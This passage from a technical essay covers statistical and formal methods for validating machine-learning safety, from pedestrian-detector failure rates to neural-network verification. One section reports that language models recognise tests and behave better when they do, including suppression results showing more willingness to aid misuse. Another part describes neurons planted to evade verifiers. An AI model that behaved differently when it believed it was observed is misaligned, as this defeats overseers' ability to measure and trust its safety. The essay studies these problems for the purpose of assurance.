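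*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reviews this work and finds that the accuracy of the crash estimates varies greatly with the measure of closeness, and also with the curve-fitting settings. The estimates are also hard to check. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) models crash risk along a road corridor, but the crash records gave locations too imprecisely to match with individual near misses, so its checks could show only that the model recognised severe near misses.

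Another approach makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a language model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. It samples from that version and weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version produces a certain answer 1,000 times as often, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. This needs far fewer samples than questioning the original model, but it estimates the risk for one request at a time, so someone still has to know which requests the model will receive. Later work tries to calculate the rate from the model's parameters without sampling.

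A car maker could record how confidently its detector reported each pedestrian and extrapolate to the point where it would miss one. This would show how close the detector came to missing someone in 30,000 failure-free encounters, which the 3/*p* rule ignores. The maker could also learn that a detector is close to its limit before anyone gets hurt. But the forecast covers only failures that the detector approaches gradually. If the detector fails to recognise a person in an unusual costume, and nobody in the test wore anything similar, the recorded scores may show no sign of the problem.

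## From an overall failure rate to a given situation

Suppose the pedestrian detector misses exactly 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and every miss happens when the sun is low and shines into the camera. If 0.5% of encounters happen in these conditions, the detector misses 2% of those pedestrians (0.0001 divided by 0.005). Someone who crosses in front of the car in these conditions is then 200 times as likely to be missed as the average pedestrian.

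The overall rate does limit the miss rate in any one situation. A situation that makes up a share *w* of encounters, with a miss rate *q*, adds *w* × *q* to the overall rate, so *q* cannot exceed the overall rate divided by *w*. For low sun, the limit is 2%. For any situation rarer than 1 encounter in 10,000, the result is above 100%, so it sets no limit. If people lying in the road are that rare, a detector could miss every one of them and still meet its requirement, provided it missed hardly anyone else.

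A test run with no misses gives little more protection. Among 30,000 random encounters, about 150 would happen in low sun, and a detector that misses 2% of those has a 5% chance of missing none of them. To support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 in low sun, the maker would need about 30,000 low-sun encounters.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a real case of this kind involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras to detect the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that the conditions had impaired its cameras, or it alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla has since changed the software that detects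 impaired visibility, and concluded from its own analysis that the change might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 and was still asking Tesla for data in July. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

Nine crashes don't give a failure rate for glare, because NHTSA does not state how often the system drove through glare safely. The count may also be too low, since gaps in Tesla's data and labels kept the company from identifying all such crashes consistently. But a crash rate averaged over all of Tesla's miles would be even less informative about how the system performs in glare.

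### What a passed test supports

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, is much more sceptical of testing. When a neural network passes a test, he writes, "it has only passed that test case, and nothing more". His example is a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answer in a huge table. It gets 120 test products right, but since nobody knows how the table came about, any number of the other entries could be wrong.

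Worden thinks that people trust a calculator because they have a short theory of how it works, from which they can prove that it handles every pair of numbers. Tests then check the theory, which also covers the untested cases. For a large network, the only complete theory is a list of billions of weights, which people can use only by running the network. He concludes that people cannot reason from the tested cases to the untested ones.

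This goes too far for failure rates. If someone draws 30,000 products at random from those that users ask for, and the table has them all right, that is good evidence that users will rarely get a wrong answer. This evidence depends on random draws from real use and a table that stays the same, not on a theory of the table. Worden himself lists a self-driving taxi among the possible safe uses of a network, if its expected safety is better than a human driver's and nobody can sabotage it, though he adds that a competent safety engineer could raise many objections. Tests can estimate expected safety because it is an average.

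His argument is right about particular cases. The 30,000 correct answers give no reason to trust the entry for 7,319 × 4,862 more than any other, or to think that products of two large primes are as reliable as the rest. We can infer something about these cases only if we assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones in some respect.

A developer can state and test that assumption. For example, the car maker might assume that in low sun the detector's miss rate does not depend on clothing. It could then test the detector in 2,000 low-sun encounters with people in dark clothes and 2,000 with people in light clothes. If the detector misses 20 of the first group and 24 of the second, chance easily explains the difference. If it misses 20 and 60, the assumption is false and the maker has to treat the two groups separately. Such tests can only examine differences that somebody thought of,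 so Worden's objection still applies to the others.

Worden also argues that an arbitrarily small change to an input might completely change the output. That is true of any system that sorts inputs into classes, including the toy detector with its two neurons. At an outline strength of 0.6, the detector reports the pedestrian when glare is just below 0.7 and misses the same pedestrian when glare is just above it. The number of real encounters that lie close to such a boundary is what matters for a safety case. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace companies, take the opposite view in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, holding that a trained model will respond consistently to similar inputs. Neither view seems safe as a general rule, because networks differ and two inputs can be similar in different ways.

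### Dividing the domain into scenarios

The most common way to supply the missing regularity is to divide the operational design domain into scenarios, such as dusk or light rain, and assume that the detector's miss rate is roughly constant within each. If scenario *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of encounters and has a miss rate *p*ᵢ, the overall miss rate is

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

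The table applies the sum to two cars with identical detectors. One drives around a city at all hours, and the other belongs to a commuter who drives towards the sun morning and evening. Miss rates and contributions are in misses per 10,000 encounters.

| Scenario | Miss rate | Share for city car | Contribution | Share for commuter | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, high sun | 0.1 | 79.5% | 0.08 | 75% | 0.08 |
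| Dusk | 1 | 15% | 0.15 | 15% | 0.15 |
| Light rain | 2 | 5% | 0.10 | 5% | 0.10 |
| Low sun | 100 | 0.5% | 0.50 | 5% | 5.00 |
| All encounters | | 100% | 0.83 | 100% | 5.33 |

The city car meets the requirement of fewer than 1 miss in 10,000, and the commuter's car fails it by a factor of five. The table shows where more testing or training would help. For the commuter's car, halving the miss rate in low sun would prevent 2.5 misses per 10,000 encounters, while eliminating every miss in the other three rows would prevent only 0.33. For the city car, halving the low-sun rate would prevent 0.25, slightly less than the 0.33 prevented by eliminating every miss in the other three rows.

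Each encounter has to belong to exactly one row, so someone must decide which row covers rain at dusk. The requirement must also be worded precisely. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" does not specify what counts as a pedestrian, how distant or hidden a pedestrian the detector must find, or how many consecutive misses the car can tolerate. Burton also suggests that a requirement can limit how failures are distributed, for example by requiring similar error rates across classes of input. If a car maker set a limit for each row as well as for the total, a row with too many failures would breach the requirement even if the overall rate was acceptable.

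The shares are uncertain too. Burton notes that nobody can fully describe how often each input occurs in something as complex as driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in use. One remedy is to replace each share with a range. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language models, estimates the shares from a log of use and fixes only the total weight *s* of the assessor's prior beliefs about them. In the standard version of this model, a scenario that appears *m* times in a log of *M* encounters has a share between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*).

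If *s* is 2 and the log holds 1,000 encounters, 5 of them with low sun, the share of low sun lies between 0.5% and 0.7%. A scenario that never appears in the log could still have a share of up to 0.2%. If the detector always failed in that scenario, it could cause as many as 20 more misses per 10,000 encounters, far more than the requirement allows. With a log of a million encounters, the maximum falls to 0.02 misses per 10,000.

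Some methods also use evidence from one scenario to assess another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) groups related tasks, so that a model's results on Python programs affect the assessor's confidence in its C++ programs. This reduces the number of tests needed but assumes regularity between scenarios as well as within them. That assumption could be wrong for the detector, because good results at dusk, when there is too little light, are weak evidence of how it will perform in low sun, when there is too much.

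A sum over listed scenarios leaves out any scenario that nobody listed. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) borrows a distinction from the economist Frank Knight between decisions under risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and decisions under uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. Logs of use can turn uncertainty into risk by providing estimates of the probabilities. They help less with an unlisted scenario, unless someone searches them for encounters that match none of the listed ones.

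### Dividing the inputs into small cells

"Low sun" covers many different images, and the detector may do well on some and badly on others. A finer method divides the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* outlined this idea for cells in which the network's answer is proven not to change. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, developed it into a working method that can use sampling instead of proof.

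The method relies on other researchers' finding that, in collections of real images, any two images with different correct labels differed by at least some minimum distance in their pixel values. If a cell is small enough compared with that distance, all the images in it should have the same correct label. The assessor then estimates how often real inputs fall in each cell, runs the network on random points from the cell and counts the errors. The overall failure rate is the same weighted sum as before, with cells in place of scenarios.

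Zhao and colleagues first tried this on points in a square, which they divided into a grid of 250 by 250 cells. They then tried it on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles).

| Data | Error on the ordinary test set | Average error over cells | Error with cells weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
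| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

On the square, weighting raises the estimate because the network makes most of its errors near the border between the two classes, where the data are also densest. On CIFAR10, the estimate is 23.4%, almost three times the ordinary test error. A test set contains only original images, and a network that classifies an original correctly can misclassify slightly altered versions of it. But the method treats every alteration within a cell as equally likely. Real changes in light or viewpoint follow other patterns, so users may see a different error rate.

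Empty cells are a more serious weakness. When a cell has no labelled examples, Zhao and colleagues run the network on random points in it and take the most common answer as correct. This works if the network is usually right there. If the detector consistently misses people in low sun and the data include no low-sun images, the method would take "no pedestrian" as the right answer and record no errors. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails in such regions. They suggest that some other method would have to find these regions, and people would then have to label examples from them.

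The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. Even if each pixel's range is split only in two, the number of cells for a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has more than 3,000 digits. For the image collections, Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most used cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At 6.74 seconds per cell, CIFAR10 took about 43 hours of computing.

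They suggest covering, say, 99% of use in this way and assuming the system fails in the rest. For the pedestrian detector, counting the other 1% of encounters as misses would by itself put the miss rate at 100 times the limit. The tested cells would have to cover more than 99.99% of use, which looks unachievable for city streets.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026), by the lead researcher on the cell method, keeps the weighting but starts from tasks instead of distances. The assessor first estimates how often users bring each task, and then how often each task takes each concrete form, such as a particular wording or image. This avoids assuming that inputs a short distance apart mean the same thing. The assessor needs evidence of how people vary their requests, and must not count the same variation both as a separate task and as a variant. Zhao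 presents this as a research programme, and nobody has yet validated it from end to end.

### Why code coverage says little

In conventional software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests have run. Low coverage is a clear warning, because tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never ran. The measure has almost no value for a neural network, because every input passes through practically all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can give 100% coverage.

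Complete coverage proves little, as the toy detector shows. One test with an outline of 0.6 and glare of 0.5 uses all three weights, makes both neurons give a positive result and reports the pedestrian correctly. That test alone completes the coverage by either count, yet the toy misses half of all pedestrians if every mix of outline and glare is equally likely. The program runs the same few multiplications on every input, so it has no untested branch for strong glare, and those multiplications give the wrong answer for some pairs of numbers.

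A count of tests per scenario is more informative, because it can show that nobody tested in low sun, but the number of scenarios covered is not a failure rate. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Tests of unusual cases are good at finding faults, but an assessor who wants a failure rate must also know how often each case occurs.

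### Over-sampling dangerous cases in simulation

Simulation lets a maker test rare and dangerous encounters as often as it wants. If the maker ran only difficult cases and reported the share that the system missed, the figure would be far higher than the miss rate in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each test by the case's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the simulation. Researchers apply the same correction to rare answers from language models.

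Suppose the maker simulates 20,000 encounters and gives half of them low sun, 100 times the real share of 0.5%. Each low-sun miss then counts as 1/100 of a miss, and each miss in other conditions counts as 1.99. If the detector misses 100 people in low sun and nobody else, the estimated overall rate is 100 × 0.01 / 20,000, or 1 in 20,000. With random sampling, the same number of tests would have included about 100 low-sun encounters and perhaps one miss, too few to estimate a rate with any precision.

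Zhao notes that such an estimate is unbiased only under the stated sampling assumptions. If low sun makes up 2% of encounters, the true rate is four times the estimate. If the simulator never produces a certain kind of encounter, weighting cannot correct for the omission. If it produces one kind much less often than it occurs on real streets, a single miss of that kind gets a large weight and can dominate the result.

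The simulated images must also affect the detector as real ones do. A maker can check this by rebuilding recorded encounters in the simulator, with the same positions, clothing and sun angle, and running the detector on both versions. It should compare the results pair by pair. Suppose the detector misses 20 of 1,000 real low-sun encounters and 20 of the 1,000 copies. The miss rates are the same, but if only two of the missed encounters are the same, the simulator is probably not reproducing whatever makes the detector fail. Improving the detector in simulation might then not improve it on the road.

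A further check is to predict results before collecting them. If the simulation implies 5 misses in the next 50,000 real encounters and reviewers find 20, something is wrong with the images, the weights or both. Zhao recommends checking every part of a reliability model against later use in this way. Both checks need real recordings, which are scarcest for dangerous encounters, and that scarcity is what made simulation attractive. If a simulator reproduces near misses well, that is some evidence that it would reproduce collisions, but the inference requires one more assumption of regularity.

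### What happens when use changes

Distribution shift means that the inputs in use differ from those in training or testing. It can change the scenarios' shares in the weighted sum, the miss rates within scenarios, or both. If only the shares change, the maker can put the new shares into the old table. The maker has to test again if the miss rates change or a new scenario appears.

A language model's overall failure rate can depend heavily on the mix of questions it receives. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on two sets of reading-comprehension questions, and it scored 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other. Its error rate was nearly five times as high on the second set, although both sets nominally test the same skill. In a hypothetical mix of nine questions of the first kind to one of the second, it would answer 87% correctly. With the proportions reversed, it would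 answer 59% correctly.

Performance can also vary widely within what looks like one task. Zhao cites an experiment in which Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of the prompts given to LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023. Accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. An assessor who tested only one format would not have seen this variation. The experiment did not measure how often people use the formats with low accuracy, so it gives no failure rate for ordinary use.

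Sometimes the system changes instead of its users. Zhao also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart. A maker that updates a detector faces the same problem in every row of its table, because the overall rate can improve while the rate in low sun gets worse.

These figures do not apply to cameras on cars, where the harmful shifts come from glare, dirt and unfamiliar streets, but they show that a shift a person would think too small to matter can change a failure rate by a large factor. Salako and Muhammad therefore limit their calculations for self-driving software to a fixed part of its operation with a stable profile. A car can also try to detect unfamiliar inputs as it drives, which limits the harm from a shift but does not make the old estimate valid again.

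### Systems that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in the same situation in use. Some language models can tell a test from real use. In October 2025 Anthropic decided not to publish full results from tests of its model Claude Haiku 4.5 in three families of extreme scenarios, which gave the model opportunities for blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company explained that the model often wrote that it was being tested, and that it probably recognised the scenarios at other times without saying so. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real case.

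The evidence has grown since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is the test report a developer publishes with a model) reports that the models recognise tests and reason about grading at significant rates, and that some of this does not show in what they write. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions much more often than earlier models did that it is being tested, and that its internal activity appears largely to distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

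To measure such effects, researchers can suppress the internal activity that goes with recognising a test and see what changes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing this and related activity made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The suppression had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The ordinary test results for misuse therefore probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was. The size of the difference is uncertain because the suppression may have had side effects of its own.

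A test of GPT-6 Astra shows how a perfect result can be weaker evidence than it appears if the model recognises that it is being tested. The test gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond the target they were allowed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the set-up was contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs.

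The result still has some value despite this objection, because Astra also stayed within its target in the runs where it wrote nothing about grading. But those runs are a fair sample of real behaviour only if a model that writes nothing about a test has not recognised it, and Anthropic's findings on its own models make that doubtful. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it together with the findings on test recognition.

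Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. In 1,000 tests, it would fail to recognise about 100 and would misbehave in about one of those. The measured failure rate would be 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in use. If the model recognised every test, even a million clean results would be no evidence of how it behaves in situations it takes to be real. Neither running more tests of the same kind nor weighting by scenario can correct this error, because the rows of the table describe the task and not whether the task looks real.

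If a system can detect signs of a test, and its training has linked those signs to different behaviour, its failure rate in tests does not reliably predict its failure rate in use. A failure in a test still proves that the system can fail in that way. At present, the problem mainly affects large language models and agents built on them. Recorded tasks from real users would give such a model fewer signs of a test than invented scenarios do.

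For the pedestrian detector, the danger is much smaller. If testers replay camera frames from real drives, the detector receives the same input it would receive on the road, and the same weights and input give the same output. Simulated frames differ from real ones, and the detector may perform better or worse on them, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for doing better in a simulator than on the street. Testers could also measure any difference by running the detector on recorded encounters and on simulated copies of them.

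## Machine-checked proofs over sets of inputs

A few lines of algebra were enough to prove what the toy detector does with every strong outline. In formal verification, a program called a verifier can do this kind of algebra for networks far too large to analyse by hand.

The user gives the verifier a network with its weights, a set of inputs, and a property that the output should have for every input in the set. For the pedestrian detector, the set might be every version of one recorded frame in which no pixel differs from the original by more than one brightness level, and the property would be that the detector reports the person. The verifier tries to prove that the property holds for the whole set or to find a counterexample, an input in the set that breaks the property. On hard problems it may run out of time before doing either.

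A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. A safety case needs soundness above all. An incomplete verifier leaves some true properties unproved, so the developer has less evidence, but an unsound one can report a false property as proved. For example, a program that searched for counterexamples for an hour and reported a proof whenever it found none would be complete, but a safety case could not rely on its proofs because the search might have missed a counterexample.

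### A small proof, step by step

Most verifiers are built around relu, the function in the toy detector's first neuron that turns negative numbers into zero. Take a network with one input *x* between 0 and 1 and the output

*y* = relu(*x*) − relu(*x* − 0.5)

and try to prove that *y* is never more than 0.6.

The simplest method tracks the range of each term separately. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, relu(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, and relu(*x* − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The largest difference these ranges allow is 1 − 0, so *y* is at most 1. This bound is true but too weak to prove the property. For *y* to reach 1, *x* would have to be 1 in the first term and 0.5 or less in the second. The method allows this because it does not account for both terms depending on the same *x*.

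A better method splits the inputs at 0.5 and keeps each term as an expression in *x*. Up to 0.5, the second term is zero, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, both terms are positive, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so *y* is never more than 0.5 and the property holds. Splitting alone would not have been enough, because with simple ranges on the upper half, the first term can still reach 1 and the second can be 0, which again gives a bound of 1.

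Verifiers can sometimes avoid the split. For any number *z*, relu(*z*) is at least *az* if *a* is between 0 and 1. Replacing the second term with this lower limit gives *y* ≤ *x* − *a*(*x* − 0.5), which is at most 1 − *a*/2. With *a* = 0 the bound is 1, as before. With *a* = 0.8 it is 0.6, which proves the property, and with *a* = 1 it is 0.5. Linear bound propagation does this for every neuron, layer by layer, while the verifier adjusts the slopes to get the tightest final bound.

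In a large network the small inaccuracies add up, and sometimes no choice of slopes gives bounds strong enough for a proof. The verifier then divides the problem in two, either by splitting the range of an input or by treating "this neuron is positive" and "this neuron gives zero" as separate cases. It computes new bounds for each part and divides again wherever they are still too weak. This procedure is called branch-and-bound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best verifiers now combine it with linear bound propagation on graphics processors.

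The number of cases can double with every neuron that might be either positive or zero. Twenty such neurons allow about a million combinations, and 300 allow about 2 × 10^90. Good bounds usually rule out most combinations at once, and understanding how the network works can shorten a proof further. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

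One set of problems in the competition shows the reason. Its designer turned logical puzzles into small ReLU networks. Solving a puzzle means finding a choice of true and false values that satisfies a list of conditions. A network's output can reach a certain value only if its puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that settled every such network quickly would also settle every such puzzle quickly.

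### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The best-known early success concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had trained 45 networks to advise an aircraft whether and how to turn when another is near. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its inputs are five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and it scores each of five possible pieces of advice. The system issues the one with the lowest score.

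In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions should have. For example, if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network should not advise that there is no conflict. "Straight ahead" and "approaching" translate directly into ranges for the network's five inputs, so the set of inputs matches the described situation almost exactly. Small run-time monitors with few inputs can suit verification for the same reason.

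Verifiers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Kaulen and colleagues write that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total. Each counterexample gives engineers an exact encounter to study in which the network violates the property.

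Each of these proofs covers one piece of advice at one moment. It does not show that two aircraft will stay apart if they follow the advice for a minute, because that also depends on how they move. Another group of problems in the competition adds the system's motion and control rules to the network. The verifier must then check, for every state within stated limits, whether a safe system stays safe. The leading verifier solved all 12 of these problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six, but each state consisted of only two to six numbers.

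### Results of the verification competition

Researchers have held the competition every year since 2020. The main track in 2025 had 2,699 problems and seven verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led from the University of Illinois. It solved 2,575 problems, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The 124 problems it left unsolved all concerned image classifiers.

The table shows some of its results from the main track and a second track.

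| Network | Weights | Numbers in one input | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photo classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

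A problem's difficulty depends on more than the size of the network. VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers use more complicated functions than ReLU, and their problem set excludes problems that simple methods could solve. Because people selected the problems this way, the percentages do not measure what share of useful properties a verifier could prove.

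The competition also included a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, the closest case to the pedestrian detector, with images 52 pixels square. The verifier had to prove that after any small change to the image, at least one output box would still identify the object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 61 of 72 images. Even the largest network in the competition, VGGNet16, has about an eightieth as many weights as NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving model.

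A year later, α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

Some of the answers were wrong. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample.

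In 2025 the organisers scored the main track twice. They first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when they reran it, and counted 62 incorrect results. They then allowed a tolerance of one millionth and counted 495. Of those 495, SobolBox produced 437. It samples inputs, and its developer describes its "proofs" as high-confidence but unsound. NNV, which sometimes uses a method with only probabilistic guarantees, produced 19. The other 39 came from CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

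Soundness was tested directly on 50 problems that each contained a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof was almost certainly false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT returned proofs for 12 of the problems and CORA for 18. Those 30 answers earned points under the exact rule.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list more incorrect results: 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum (which had none the year before) and one for α,β-CROWN. Another 955 came from a new tool, Agate, whose developer blames a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. Errors are rarely found in the best verifiers' results, but a safety case that relies on one proof needs some reason to believe that this proof is correct.

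### The proved network and the running one

Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. In the 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. The answer is 1 in the 64-bit format, or in the 32-bit format if the computer does the subtraction first.

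Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, misled verifiers by adding neurons to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The added neurons compute a sum whose result depends on the number format or the order of addition. Depending on that result, the network either works normally and gets 98% of test images right, or changes its answers and gets 0.1% right. One version failed when a standard software library ran it on a graphics processor one image at a time, but worked when the library processed ten images at once.

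Szász and colleagues tried eight verification methods on these networks. All eight detected the easiest version, in which simple bounds happen to include the bad result, but none detected the version triggered by the number format or the hardest version triggered by the order of addition. The verifiers' proofs were about the ideal network, which does lack the bad behaviour.

Somebody has to plant such neurons, so the experiment does not show that rounding endangers a network trained without tampering. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false proofs in three ordinary image classifiers and found them only for changes to the image of about two millionths or less. A search at the usual limits of 0.14 to 0.3 found none.

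Murray then added a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer of each network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in floating point they leave large rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy hardly changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and a verifier that assumed exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a classifier of small photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. 32-bit rounding probably poses little risk to a car maker that trains its own detector, but a car maker that buys one could not rule out the problem by checking the detector's accuracy.

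Murray's remedy is to include rounding in the proof. The method starts from the margin *m*, which is the lead of the winning answer's score over another answer's. It calculates a number *L*, the most that this margin can change per unit of change in the input. If the input may change by up to *ε*, the answer is safe in exact arithmetic when *m* is greater than *Lε*. Murray adds a limit *D* on the total effect of rounding anywhere within that range, so the condition becomes

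*m* > *Lε* + *D*

Suppose a detector's "pedestrian" score leads by 3, the lead can change by at most *L* = 10 per unit of change in the input, and the input can change by at most *ε* = 0.2. The change in the input can then reduce the lead by at most 2, so the proof succeeds if rounding can reduce it by less than 1 more.

On five of Murray's six main test networks, this allowance reduced the share of certified inputs by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points. On the sixth, the photograph classifier, the share fell from 46% to 19%, but using measurements from a more precise run raised it to 33%. Each check took a few thousandths of a second on a laptop. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified no inputs. This is a serious limit for cars, because specialised chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers to save time and power.

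Engineers could also verify the program that runs the network, as they do with conventional software. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of network code. One piece computes *x*/(|*x*| + 1), which never falls as *x* rises in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic gives 0.9375 for 15 and slightly less for 15.000003. The largest networks had only 170,000 weights, and the verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. On average, they gave the right answer for 11% of the pieces and a wrong one for 3%.

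For now, the most practical course is probably to control how the network runs. Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation can be sound for a deployed network if developers fix the precision, the rounding and the order of every addition, and the verifier follows them exactly. DeepSeek-AI's bit-for-bit reproducible routines suggest that developers can fix these settings even for very large models, with some extra engineering work.

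The two networks differ in size as well as rounding, and a proof about a simplified detector does not apply to the one in the car. To make verification feasible, the competition's YOLO problems replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network, and the vision transformers had only two or three layers.

### Nobody can write down the set of pedestrian images

ACAS Xu's designers could define "straight ahead and approaching" with five ranges of numbers, but nobody can define "an image that contains a pedestrian at dusk" that way. Researchers therefore usually start from an image with a known label and prove that the network's answer stays the same for all slightly altered versions of it. In the transformer problems, for example, each colour value could change by at most one part in 255.

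Such a set is huge, but still tiny compared with the range of images a camera may record in use. If each pixel in a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels can stay the same or move up or down by one level, the number of possible versions has 4,772 digits, and one proof can cover them all. But if the number of dusk images with a pedestrian has more than 23,000 digits, as in the earlier example, the number of such proofs needed to cover them would have more than 18,000 digits. Two frames taken a moment apart usually differ by more than one level in many pixels, so even the next frame from the same camera would probably fall outside the proof.

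Larger changes to the input are harder to prove safe, and often they are unsafe. The 2025 competition had 45 problems about networks that read traffic signs, in which each pixel value could change by between 1 and 15. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 and proved none safe.

This kind of proof also shows only that the answer does not change. If the detector misses the person in the original frame, the same method could prove that it misses the person in every altered version. The property has to include the right answer, which a person has to supply for each image.

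Some researchers define the set of inputs by a physical change. One set of competition problems covers every view from an indoor camera that moves or turns slightly. Most of these proofs succeeded, but the movements were around a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in less than a microsecond. A change in overall brightness would suit the pedestrian detector better, because it happens on real roads and can be described by one number, though the proof would still cover only one recorded person in one pose.

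A more ambitious approach uses a second network to define the set. In one group of problems, a generator draws a small camera image of a vehicle from its distance and four settings for the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs, so it can prove that the estimate is close for every distance and setting within given ranges. In 2025 three verifiers solved all 21 problems, proving nine and finding counterexamples for the other 12.

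A car maker could build a similar generator for images of pedestrians at dusk. The proof would then cover something close to a situation described in words, but only for the images the generator can produce. As with a simulator, the maker would need separate evidence that real pedestrians at dusk look like those images.

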